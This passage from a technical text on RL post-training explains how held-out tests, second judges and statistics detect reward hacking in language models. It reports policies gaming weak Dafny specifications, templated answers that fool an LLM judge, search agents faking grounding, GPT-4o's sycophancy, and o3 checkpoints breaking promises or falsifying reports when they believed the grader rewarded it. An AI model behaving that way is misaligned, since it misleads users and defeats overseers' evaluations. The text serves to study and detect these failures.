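Rewarding answers that match the majority can be accurate early in training even when the majority is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of individual rewards were. The policy's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the wrong majority answer, and so correctly earned no reward. This effect disappears as training makes the answers more alike.

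He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied rewards that come from a model's own signals, including majority answers and measures of confidence. They found that the approach produced promising early gains but then reached limits. According to Gupta and Joshi, every such reward that He and colleagues tested on a large training set eventually caused a collapse, by roughly step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In one majority-answer run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in some 260 steps while the reward kept rising. In a run from another study, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the training reward rose.

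A stable average can also hide losses on particular problems. Gupta and Joshi report a study of three models trained on their own majority answers. The models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Average single-try accuracy stayed flat or rose because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

Majority-answer training can still help a great deal on small sets of questions. In one experiment, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. He et al. consider such small-scale use valuable and propose using the step at which a model collapses to judge how well it would respond to reinforcement learning in general.

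Larger runs need some outside check on the answers, but it doesn't have to cover every question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which using correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers selected which problems to label, but not when the problems were chosen at random. In another study, training rewarded the majority answer only after a computer had checked a formal proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40% across nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56% it reached when trained with a full answer key.

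## Held-out tests during training

Any proxy reward needs an outside check that draws on more than the policy's own answers. The usual check is a held-out test, which trainers run on checkpoints during training. The test can use new prompts, a new grader, a new task or some combination, and the choice determines which faults it can reveal.

Testing on new prompts with the training grader reveals policy overfitting but usually misses reward hacking, because a trick that fools the grader on one prompt tends to work on others. A new grader can reveal the trick if it makes different mistakes from the training grader. A new task, meaning another benchmark with its own prompts and standard for a good answer, also shows whether the improvement was limited to the kind of work in the training set.

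The gap between training reward and gold score splits in the same way:

training reward − gold score = (training reward − same grader on new prompts) + (same grader on new prompts − gold score on new prompts)

For the invented run in the earlier table, the three scores at the last checkpoint were 0.80, 0.78 and 0.52. Policy overfitting accounts for 0.02 of the 0.28 gap between the first and last scores, and the grader accounts for 0.26. This breakdown is valid only if the new prompts are about as hard as the training prompts. If they come from a different benchmark, their scores can't be compared directly with the training scores, so the useful information is mainly in the changes between checkpoints.

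### New prompts, same grader

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write programs in Dafny. A Dafny programmer writes a formal specification of what the program must do, and software tries to prove that the code meets it for every input. A program earned a reward of 1.0 if the proof succeeded, 0.1 if the code only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Programs that altered the specification or switched off the proof also earned 0.

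The policy trained on 618 problems. Every five updates, it made one attempt at each of 265 held-out problems, with the same reward:

| Update step | Passes through the data | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.022 |
| 430 | 11.3 | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 | 13.2 | 0.752 | 0.539 |

At update 430 the policy did about as well on new problems as on its training problems. By update 500 the training reward had risen by 0.157 and the validation reward had fallen by 0.042. Tan takes this as a sign of overfitting, which is plausible after 13 passes through a small dataset. But the fall amounts to only about 11 of 265 problems, so noise might explain it. The training curve is noisy too, since each point comes from a batch of 16 problems.

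This test could not show whether the programs did what people wanted. The software logged the policy's answers to five of the validation problems, and Tan read them. In one problem, the specification required only that the result not be negative, and the policy's program returned 0. In another, the specification included a helper function that calculated the answer, and the program just called that function. Dafny correctly accepted both programs because they met their specifications.

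The training and validation problems came from the same collection, so both sets contained weak specifications and the policy could use the same shortcuts on both. The peak of 0.581 therefore overstates how often the policy solved the intended problem, though five examples are too few to estimate by how much.

Tan then had a language model rate a larger collection of tasks for difficulty, how well each specification matched its description, and how much of the solution it revealed. Filtering on these ratings kept 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks. In a new run on the remaining tasks, held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by update 120, then fell to 0.097 by update 150. Training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090.

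Training and held-out reward were only 0.05 apart at update 120 and 0.007 apart at update 150. An alarm based on the gap between them would not have gone off, although held-out reward had dropped by more than half. Detecting this kind of decline requires tracking the held-out reward itself as well as the gap. Overfitting is a poor explanation for the decline, because the policy got worse on its training problems too.

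### A second reward model

An early test that scored policies with a second reward model came from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Bai, Jones and colleagues split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each, calling them the train and test preference models. They trained policies only against the train model and scored them with both.

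The two scores agreed closely until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the train model scored the policy higher on average than the test model did. The scores agreed for longer when the reward models were larger. Bai and colleagues concluded that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the train model.

The second reward model doesn't have to be better than the first, as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose training raises the train model's score by 3.0 points, of which 1.0 is real improvement, 1.2 comes from errors that both models share, and 0.8 comes from errors that only the train model makes. If the test model's own errors average out, its score rises by 2.2. The gap of 0.8 correctly indicates overfitting, but it is less than half of the 2.0 points that came from errors. The test model's score is also still rising, so it would not show where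 real quality peaked.

The two reward models probably shared errors because the same crowdworkers had supplied both halves of the data. Bai and colleagues note that these workers often preferred responses containing broken web links, so a reward model trained on either half could learn to score such responses highly. They therefore call the experiment inconclusive.

Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* lists sources of error, taken from the researcher John Schulman. They include estimation error, where a reward model overfits its training comparisons, and approximation error, where it cannot represent people's preferences exactly. Splitting the data between two reward models exposes estimation error, because the models overfit different comparisons. It is much less useful for approximation error, because two models of the same design are likely to misrepresent those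 preferences in similar ways.

Bai and colleagues describe a more rigorous test, in which people compare responses from different checkpoints. They did this for some runs and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. The policies improved a great deal over training, but their Elo scores did not match the reward model's predictions. Even this test shares some errors with the reward, because crowdworkers both judged the checkpoints and supplied the training comparisons. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

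The same project shows how new prompts can miss a problem with the reward. At an earlier stage, many policies gave exaggerated responses to even slightly sensitive prompts, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. On held-out prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the reward model gave one policy scores near the top of the range it had assigned to its training data, but the policy's helpfulness scores were nowhere near the top of their range. Scoring the two kinds of prompt separately revealed this imbalance, which a single average could have hidden.

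### A new judge and a new task

Yang and colleagues changed both the task and the grader for their held-out tests. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions in one run and science questions in another, with GPT-4o-mini grading responses against rubrics. Every 20 updates, they tested the medical policy on HealthBench-Hard, which has 1,000 prompts and rubrics written by physicians, and the science policy on ResearchQA, a set of questions about scholarly research. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the test responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from a different developer, served as the gold judge.

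On the medical test, both judges' scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near update 240 and fell to about 28% by update 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The decline was much steeper on the science test, where the gold score peaked at 67.5% near update 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by update 600. Neither decline was visible in the training reward, which averaged 98.0% in the medical run and 94.8% in the science run over the last 200 updates.

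The training judge's score still rose on medical prompts and rubrics that were new to the policy, so changing the task was not enough to reveal the decline. A new task exposes this kind of hacking only if it is scored without relying on the judge that the policy has learned to satisfy.

When the two judges disagreed, the training judge was almost always the more lenient. At update 600, the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected 41.5% of the criteria on the medical test, while the reverse happened for 2.5%. On the science test, the figures were 43.4% and 0.1%. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science response reached the length limit.

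### Why a constant bias cannot bend the curve

The gold judge is a language model too, so its scores may be wrong. As explained earlier, a fixed bias moves the whole gold curve up or down without changing its shape. Random mistakes at a fixed rate do alter the shape, but only by flattening it. Let the judge accept a criterion that the response meets with probability a, and one that it does not meet with probability f. If the response meets a share Q of the criteria, the expected score is

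f + (a − f) × Q

With a = 0.8 and f = 0.1, a fall in true quality from 0.60 to 0.40 appears as a fall from 0.52 to 0.38. As long as a is larger than f and neither changes, the errors make the measured decline smaller than the true one but cannot create a decline where there is none.

As the policy learned to write in templates, the training judge accepted more and more criteria that the gold judge rejected. The error rate f in the formula was therefore rising, which can raise a score while quality falls.

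A gold judge could have the opposite problem. Suppose it takes 10 points off any templated answer, regardless of content, and templates spread from 20% of responses to 80%. The average score falls by 6 points with no change in quality. That could account for the whole medical decline of about 3 points. It is a less convincing explanation for the science run, because even if templates had spread from none of the responses to all of them, the judge would have had to deduct 21.5 points for style alone.

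Yang and colleagues argue against this kind of bias with supporting evidence, such as the templated responses and the kinds of criteria that the training judge wrongly accepted. Medical or scientific experts could check for it more directly by grading a sample of responses from the peak and from the end of each run.

### What dropping criteria changed

Yang and colleagues also tried to slow the decline. Their method, Rubric Dropout, removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every update, always leaving at least three. It scores all 16 rollouts for a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so comparing them is still fair. Tests always use the full rubric.

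This might help because a shortcut that satisfies one criterion gets a less consistent reward than a broad improvement. Suppose two responses each beat the rest of their group by 4 points, one by meeting a single criterion of weight 4 and the other by meeting four criteria of weight 1. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. But the first response loses its whole lead half the time, while the second loses it only one time in 16.

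Yang and colleagues offer this mechanism only as an intuition. The average lead is the same in both cases, so dropout should slow the learning of shortcuts but not prevent it.

These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, in per cent. All columns except the peak are averages over updates 400 to 600, and "overcredited" means criteria that the training judge accepted and the gold judge rejected:

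| Test | Criteria dropped | Peak gold score | Late gold score | Overcredited | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

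Dropout reduced the late decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the gold score on the science test still fell 16.4 points from its peak. Its advantage over ordinary training lasted when Yang and colleagues extended the runs to two passes through the data. Dropping 60% of the medical criteria was slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover everything that mattered.

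Someone with access to the gold curve could do better by stopping early than by using dropout. The ordinary science run peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points above the late average of either dropout run. Dropout is more useful to someone who has no gold judge and might train for too long.

Repeated criteria weaken the method. If two criteria test the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, both are dropped together only a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a unit. They report late gold scores 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than with independent dropout, across three model sizes and both tests.

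Most of these comparisons rest on one run per setting. The exception is a 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts. Two runs with half the criteria dropped had late gold scores of 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the single run without dropout. The 3.1-point gap between the two dropout runs is larger than the 2-point medical gain in the table. It also makes the grouped version hard to judge. That version scored 25.1% and 25.9%, which is 1.1 points worse than ordinary dropout in the earlier runs and 2.8 points better in the later runs. Yang and colleagues report the later comparison. The evidence for dropout is stronger on the science test, where the larger model gained 6 to 7 points.

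### A simpler grader

A new grader can be much simpler than the training reward, as it was for the busy-looking search agent described earlier. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, trained this 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching for information. In training, the agent earned points for words that its answer shared with the correct answer and for words that appeared in the passages it had retrieved. It lost points for making many searches, repeating them or formatting them wrongly.

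The held-out test checked only whether the final answer matched the correct one. Accuracy on this test fell from 26.8% to 19.9% between updates 500 and 1,000. Verma says in one place that the training score held at 0.50, and in another that it was still rising at update 500 and was about 0.50 at update 1,000. The training score doesn't show the decline in either account. By update 1,000, the agent scored about 88% for grounding its answers in what it had retrieved, so it had learned to make its answers look well supported while getting fewer of them right.

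The reward terms for good search habits, such as grounding, counted even when the answer was wrong. Verma fixed this by multiplying them by a number that is zero when the answer shares no words with the correct one and rises to 0.73 for a perfect answer.

The size of the fall is uncertain. Verma reports that two later evaluations of another checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and about 23.1%. That difference, which Verma had not been able to explain, is larger than the 6.9-point fall. Comparing checkpoints reliably requires making sure that both are evaluated on exactly the same test.

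### Held-out tests that missed the problem

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an example given by Lambert, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

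OpenAI's offline evaluations before release, which covered maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

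The A/B test used new prompts and new people, but it was probably not very independent of the training reward. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test used the same kind of rating as one of its measures. If people tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, sycophancy would raise both the reward and the test result. OpenAI does not make this point about its A/B test, though it says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and that this likely amplified the problem.

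The offline evaluations covered many tasks but did not test for sycophancy, the behaviour that had got worse. The expert testers were the only graders who noticed anything wrong, and they had no score to set against the favourable numbers. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is qualitative.

This episode involves two released versions of a model, so it does not show quality rising and falling within one run. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data. Its early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together, partly by weakening the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

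#### Leaked test items

A held-out test can also fail because some of it was in the training data. Yang and colleagues found this overlap in their science experiment, because the training set's developers had built it from ResearchQA. Only 368 of the 703 test prompts were absent from the training data, and the results above use those 368. On all 703, the trends were the same but slightly weaker.

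Suppose the gold score falls by 20 points on new prompts but only 10 points on familiar ones. If 52% of the test prompts are new, the score on the full test falls by about 15 points. If the score on familiar prompts instead rose by 22 points, the score on the full test would not fall.

If the test leaked into the model's training data before reinforcement learning began, its scores may be too high at every checkpoint, but a later decline can still show. A leak is more likely to hide a decline when the policy is training on the test prompts, because its advantage on them can grow throughout the run. The clean prompts in the science test also shared no rubric criteria with the training set, so the policy could not have learned those criteria in advance.

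#### Models that respond to being graded

The hardest case for held-out tests is a policy that infers what a grader rewards and behaves accordingly. It might do well even on a new task with new prompts and a new grader, as long as it works out what the test rewards. It could behave differently when it infers that something else is rewarded.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how far this was true of OpenAI's o3 model at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership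 wants, and did not show any model acting on that information.

Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. Keeping the promise meant failing the task. This is how often they broke it:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
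| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint looks much more honest than the early one if it believes that the grader rewards honesty, and much less honest if it believes the opposite. If the model recognised that it was being tested for honesty, its score could therefore improve even though it had become less reliable. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

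Højmark and colleagues also tested the model on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests and four checkpoints, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its choices changed little when the conflict did not involve the grader. This is evidence that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, not to authorities in general. The trend was clear on some tests and weak or mixed on others.

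The researchers implanted the beliefs through training because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In some transcripts, which they chose as examples, a model sided with the user because it thought the graders would reward that. However, this method requires far too much training to repeat every 20 updates. The style experiment alone required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint.

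Every copy believed that a grader existed, and only the grader's supposed preference changed, so the experiment did not compare graded settings with ungraded ones. Højmark and colleagues expect a model that depends on graders to behave less reliably without oversight, but these results do not test that. The models came from a run without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

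The table matches each failure with a test that can miss it and one that can expose it:

| Failure | Test that can miss it | Test that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy overfitting | Reward on training prompts | Same grader on new prompts |
| Performance falls on training and new prompts together | Gap between training and held-out reward | Level of the held-out reward |
| Policy exploits errors peculiar to one reward model | Same reward model on new prompts | Reward model trained on different comparisons |
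| Policy exploits errors common to all the labelers | Second reward model trained on the same labelers' choices | Independent experts |
| Policy exploits weak specifications | New problems from the same collection | Reading the programs, or testing them against the intended task |
| Policy satisfies the training judge with templates | Training judge on a new task | Different judge on the same responses |
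| Good search habits replace correct answers | Combined reward | Exact match with the correct answer |
| Sycophancy | General benchmarks and user ratings | Test written for sycophancy, or expert testers |
| Test prompts leak into training | Score on the full test set | Score on prompts absent from training |
| Honesty depends on what the grader is thought to want | Honesty test that the model recognises | Same task after implanting opposite beliefs about the grader |

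## Telling a real decline from noise and choosing a checkpoint

Even a well-chosen held-out test gives a slightly different score each time a trainer runs it. If one checkpoint scores 64% and a later one scores 59%, the policy may have got worse, or the earlier score may have been high by chance. Chance is a more plausible explanation when the test is small or when the trainer picked those two checkpoints out of many.

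### Two sources of noise

The prompts in a test are a sample of all the prompts it could have contained, and another sample might have been easier. The responses are a sample too, because a policy can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that the two sources add up. For n independent prompts,

variance of the test score = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt) / n

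The standard error is the square root of this. If each response is simply right or wrong, and the policy answers each prompt once, it reduces to

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers. A score of 60% on 500 prompts has a standard error of 2.2 points. On the 30 problems of one year's AIME, it is 8.9 points.

Sampling several responses to each prompt reduces only the variance within prompts. In Miller's example, the policy's chances of success on different prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between prompts is then 1/12 and the variance within them averages 1/6. Two responses per prompt reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of responses can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

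The formula also assumes that the prompts are unrelated. MGSM contains 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Miller found that the standard error on it was 1.62 points after allowing for this overlap, compared with 0.86 from the simple formula. Similarly, if the video agent's scores on validation tasks from the same film had a correlation of 0.2, its 81 tasks would give about as much information as 23 independent ones.

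Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. At temperature zero, a policy always gives its most probable answer. If the probability it assigns to the correct answer on a true/false question falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it still gets full marks, so the decline doesn't show in the score.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured sampling noise by testing nine models 20 times each on three maths benchmarks, changing only the random seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The top of that range is probably too high, because independent sampling on 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and most of the AIME figures in their later, standardised results are between 3 and 6. Their advice to average at least ten evaluations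 on such small tests is sound either way.

Hardware and evaluation software can change a model's score even when it is averaged over repeated samples. On the 2024 AIME, one model's score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds. Another model's score fell from 22.2% to 17.7% when the evaluation software changed, but each score used only three seeds, so much of that gap could be sampling noise. A trainer who changes the hardware or software partway through a run should score the earlier checkpoints again.

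### Comparing answers to the same prompts

Checkpoints from one run usually take the same test, so an unusually hard set of prompts lowers all their scores together. Comparing answers prompt by prompt removes most of that shared noise. Here are invented results for two checkpoints on 500 prompts:

| | Later checkpoint right | Later checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier checkpoint right** | 270 | 50 |
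| **Earlier checkpoint wrong** | 25 | 155 |

The earlier checkpoint scores 320/500, or 64%, and the later one 295/500, or 59%. If we treat the scores as coming from separate tests, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points. The 5-point fall is therefore only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

But the checkpoints agree on 425 prompts, and those prompts say nothing about which is better. On the other 75, the earlier checkpoint wins 50 to 25. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. The paired standard error is

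√(75 − 25²/500) / 500

or 1.7 points, so the same fall is now 2.9 standard errors. The extra precision costs nothing except keeping the individual results.

The same approach shows how large a test needs to be. To detect a true difference of δ 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, Miller's formula requires about

n = 7.85 × (variance of the paired difference on one prompt) / δ²

Miller's worked example asks for 969 prompts to detect a difference of 3 points with no sampling noise. It contains a slip. With the stated correlation of 0.5 between the two models' chances of success on each prompt, the variance is 1/12, not 1/9, and the answer is about 730. Adding sampling noise back, with chances of success again spread evenly from 0 to 1, gives these requirements:

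| Correlation between checkpoints | Prompts needed, one response each | Prompts needed, ten responses each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,600 | 1,020 |
| 0.9 | 3,050 | 440 |

Two checkpoints from the same run probably score poorly on the same prompts, so the second row is likely the better match for them. Most of the remaining noise then comes from sampling, and extra responses per prompt reduce it a great deal. This is especially useful when prompts are scarce, as they are when physicians write the rubrics.

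### Why the best checkpoint looks too good

Suppose a policy's quality never changes and a trainer tests it 30 times. Each score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest score will almost certainly be above the true quality, because it has the largest upward error.

To estimate how far the best score is above the true quality, let Φ(x) be the chance that one error is below x standard deviations. The chance that all 30 errors are below x is Φ(x)³⁰, which equals one half when Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/30) = 0.977, at x = 2.0. The median of the highest error is therefore 2.0 standard deviations. The mean is slightly higher, at 2.04, because the highest error is occasionally very large. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best score is on average 3.1 points above the true quality.

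The bias grows slowly with the number of evaluations:

| Evaluations | Expected highest error, in standard deviations | With a noise of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

Picking the highest-scoring of 30 checkpoints is a form of best-of-n sampling, with checkpoints in place of responses and a noisy test in place of the reward model. If true quality is flat, the chosen checkpoint is as good as the other 29. But its score is inflated, so the next evaluation will probably be lower even if nothing has gone wrong.

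Only noise that differs between checkpoints contributes to the bias. Noise that raises or lowers all the scores together cannot affect which is highest. If the errors of any two checkpoints have correlation ρ, the expected bias is

2.04 × noise × √(1 − ρ)

In Miller's example with one response per prompt, the choice of prompts accounts for a third of the variance. For checkpoints whose quality does not change, ρ is therefore 1/3, which reduces the bias from 3.1 points to 2.5.

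The Dafny run's held-out score fell 4.2 points from its peak, but that fall is not evidence of a decline by itself. Tan tested the run about 100 times, and each score had a standard error of about 3 points. Even if only the 20 evaluations nearest the top could have produced the peak, and a third of the variance was shared across evaluations, sampling noise would make the peak about 4.6 points too high on average.

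### Two reported declines

The rubric experiments by Yang and colleagues produced 30 gold scores per run. Without Rubric Dropout, the medical score fell from a best of 31.2 to a late average of 28.2, and the science score fell from 67.5 to about 46 at the last update.

With 1,000 medical prompts and a score of about 30%, the standard error is at most 1.5 points if the prompts are independent. If all of that noise were independent between checkpoints, a policy that never changed would show a gap of 3.1 points between its best score and its late average. The reported gap is 3.0 points, which is about what chance alone would produce under this assumption.

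The assumption is too pessimistic, though. All the checkpoints answered the same 1,000 prompts, so some of the noise is shared. The scores also vary less than right-or-wrong marks would, because responses get partial credit for meeting some of a prompt's criteria.

Yang and colleagues' other medical runs give a rough estimate of the remaining noise. They trained seven versions of the 8-billion-parameter model: one with the ordinary reward, five with different dropout rates, and one with POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which a prompt's rollouts differ. The seven best scores fell between 30.6 and 31.5, a span of 0.9 points. The best of 30 noisy scores varies about half as much as a single score, and seven draws typically span 2.7 standard deviations, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points would usually spread the seven peaks over about 2 points. The smaller observed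 span suggests noise of about 0.7 points, which would inflate the best score by about 1.4 points. On that estimate, roughly half of the medical decline is real.

The science decline is far too large to be due to chance. With 368 prompts and a score of 67.5%, the standard error is 2.4 points. Across 30 such scores, chance alone would make the best one about 5 points too high and separate the highest from the lowest by 10 points on average, but the observed fall was 21.5 points.

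The order of the scores also helps distinguish a real decline from noise. If true quality is flat, the best score is an isolated spike that is equally likely to occur at any checkpoint, and later scores scatter around the same average as earlier ones. A smooth decline over ten or more checkpoints does not fit this pattern. All three of the larger model's science runs, with and without dropout, peaked near update 200. If "near" means within 40 updates, the chance of the other two peaks landing that close to the first by luck is about 1 in 36.

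Averaging scores over windows of checkpoints uses this order. If the noise is independent between evaluations and has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of 11 evaluations has a standard error of 0.45 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.64. A fall of 2 points from one window to the next would then be more than three standard errors. However, the trainer has to fix the windows in advance, because the average of a window centred on the highest score is still somewhat inflated by the luck in that score.

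A smooth decline across checkpoints is unlikely to be evaluation noise, but it does not show that a second training run would decline too. Neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so a run that gets worse by chance will score badly at many checkpoints in a row.

### Choosing on one set and reporting on another

To avoid reporting an inflated best score, a trainer can choose the checkpoint on one held-out set and report its score on another. A trainer with 1,000 prompts could use half for each. The reported score would have a larger standard error than if it used all 1,000, but selecting the checkpoint would not bias it. To claim a decline, the trainer should test the chosen checkpoint and a late one on the second set and compare their answers to each prompt.

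Sampling new responses to the old prompts is a cheaper but weaker remedy. It removes lucky answers but not a lucky match between the checkpoint and those particular prompts. The re-evaluations by Hochlehnert and colleagues show why this matters. They averaged ten new evaluations of each model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. These are the gains over the model from which each run started, in points:

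| Trained model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| LIMR | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero (7 billion parameters) | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 8.0 |

LIMR and Oat-Zero kept their gains on the 2024 problems when tested with new seeds, but the gains disappeared on newer problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting. The same pattern would appear if developers had chosen checkpoints or settings by their 2024 scores, or if the starting model had already seen the 2024 problems. DeepScaleR's gain carried over to the newer problems and was more than three times the standard error from sampling on both tests, which is good evidence of a lasting improvement.

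Other gains mostly disappeared even on the original test. The reported gains for Open-RS, a family of three small models, were 10 to 15 points. When the three models and their starting model were tested under the same conditions, the gains on the 2024 AIME were only 0.2 to 2.6 points.

In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried three lengths for a stage of further text-prediction training, before any reinforcement learning. The benchmark averages were 65.07, 65.12 and 64.85, and they kept the version with the highest. Differences that small hardly identify a best length, but the choice did little harm because the alternatives were nearly as good. Their larger model shows why it helps to choose by a benchmark rather than by training loss. A setting with a final training loss of 1.52 scored 67.65, slightly below the model before this training, while one with a worse loss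 of 1.66 scored 68.47.

Comparing training methods by their best checkpoints can hide real differences. POW3R's best medical score was 31.0, almost the same as the ordinary run's 31.2. But over updates 400 to 600, POW3R averaged 27.0 while the ordinary run averaged 28.2, and POW3R scored lower at every matched checkpoint. Yang and colleagues therefore compare methods over that fixed window. Scoring higher at every matched checkpoint is still weaker evidence than it seems, because the checkpoints all come from one pair of runs.

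Measuring how much scores vary by chance between training runs requires repeating the training, not just adding evaluation seeds. Two dropout runs with identical settings had late medical scores that differed by 3.1 points, which gives a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Taken at face value, that means detecting a 2-point difference 80% of the time would require about 19 runs of each method, while a 7-point difference would require about two. An estimate from two runs is very rough, but it shows why a single run per method can support a claim of a large effect but not a small one.

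### When to stop

A trainer who keeps every checkpoint can choose among them after the run. A stopping rule saves computation and also helps when gold scores are too expensive to collect often.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a rule that needs no gold scores during training. They represent a policy as a point in a high-dimensional space, where each coordinate is how often the policy takes a given action in a given situation, with later actions counting for less. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of its position, so each reward has one direction in which it rises fastest. Let θ be the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction.

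Suppose the next update moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. The proxy then rises at cos φ times its fastest possible rate. In the worst case, the true reward's direction lies on the far side of the proxy's, at an angle φ + θ to the move. The true reward still rises if φ + θ is less than 90°, which is the same as

cos φ > sin θ

The rule is to stop as soon as this fails. If θ is at most 30°, the trainer stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below half its maximum, because sin 30° is 0.5. If θ is 60°, the trainer has to stop sooner, when the gain falls below 87% of its maximum. The angle φ grows during training because probabilities cannot fall below zero. Once the policy has stopped taking some action, it can no longer move straight in the proxy's direction.

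They tested the rule on small simulated problems, such as finding a way across a grid. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, and stopping early prevented every one of these declines. Stopping early also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is so large because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward within the allowed angle might fall, even if the actual true reward would have kept rising.

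Applying the rule to a language model would be difficult. The list of situations includes every possible beginning of a response, and Karwowski and colleagues warn that estimating the frequencies from samples may take substantial resources and give noisy results. The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than the assumed one. They suggest estimating the angle with expert judgments of the true reward, but a team with enough of those judgments could track the gold score instead. For language models, the result is most useful for explaining why a slowing proxy reward can be a reason to stop. A KL penalty can have a similar effect to stopping early, as described above.

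A simpler method is a patience rule, which stops training when the held-out score has not beaten its previous best for a set number of evaluations. The score has to come from a grader that can detect the decline.

A short patience ends training too soon when the scores are noisy. Suppose true quality is rising by 0.3 points per evaluation, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and one lucky score lands 3 points above the true curve. The chance that none of the next five scores beats it is about 62%, so a patience of five would probably end a run that was still improving. Applying the rule to a moving average of several evaluations makes this mistake less likely. A longer patience uses more computation but doesn't reduce the quality of the chosen checkpoint, provided the trainer has saved the earlier checkpoints and can go back to the best one.

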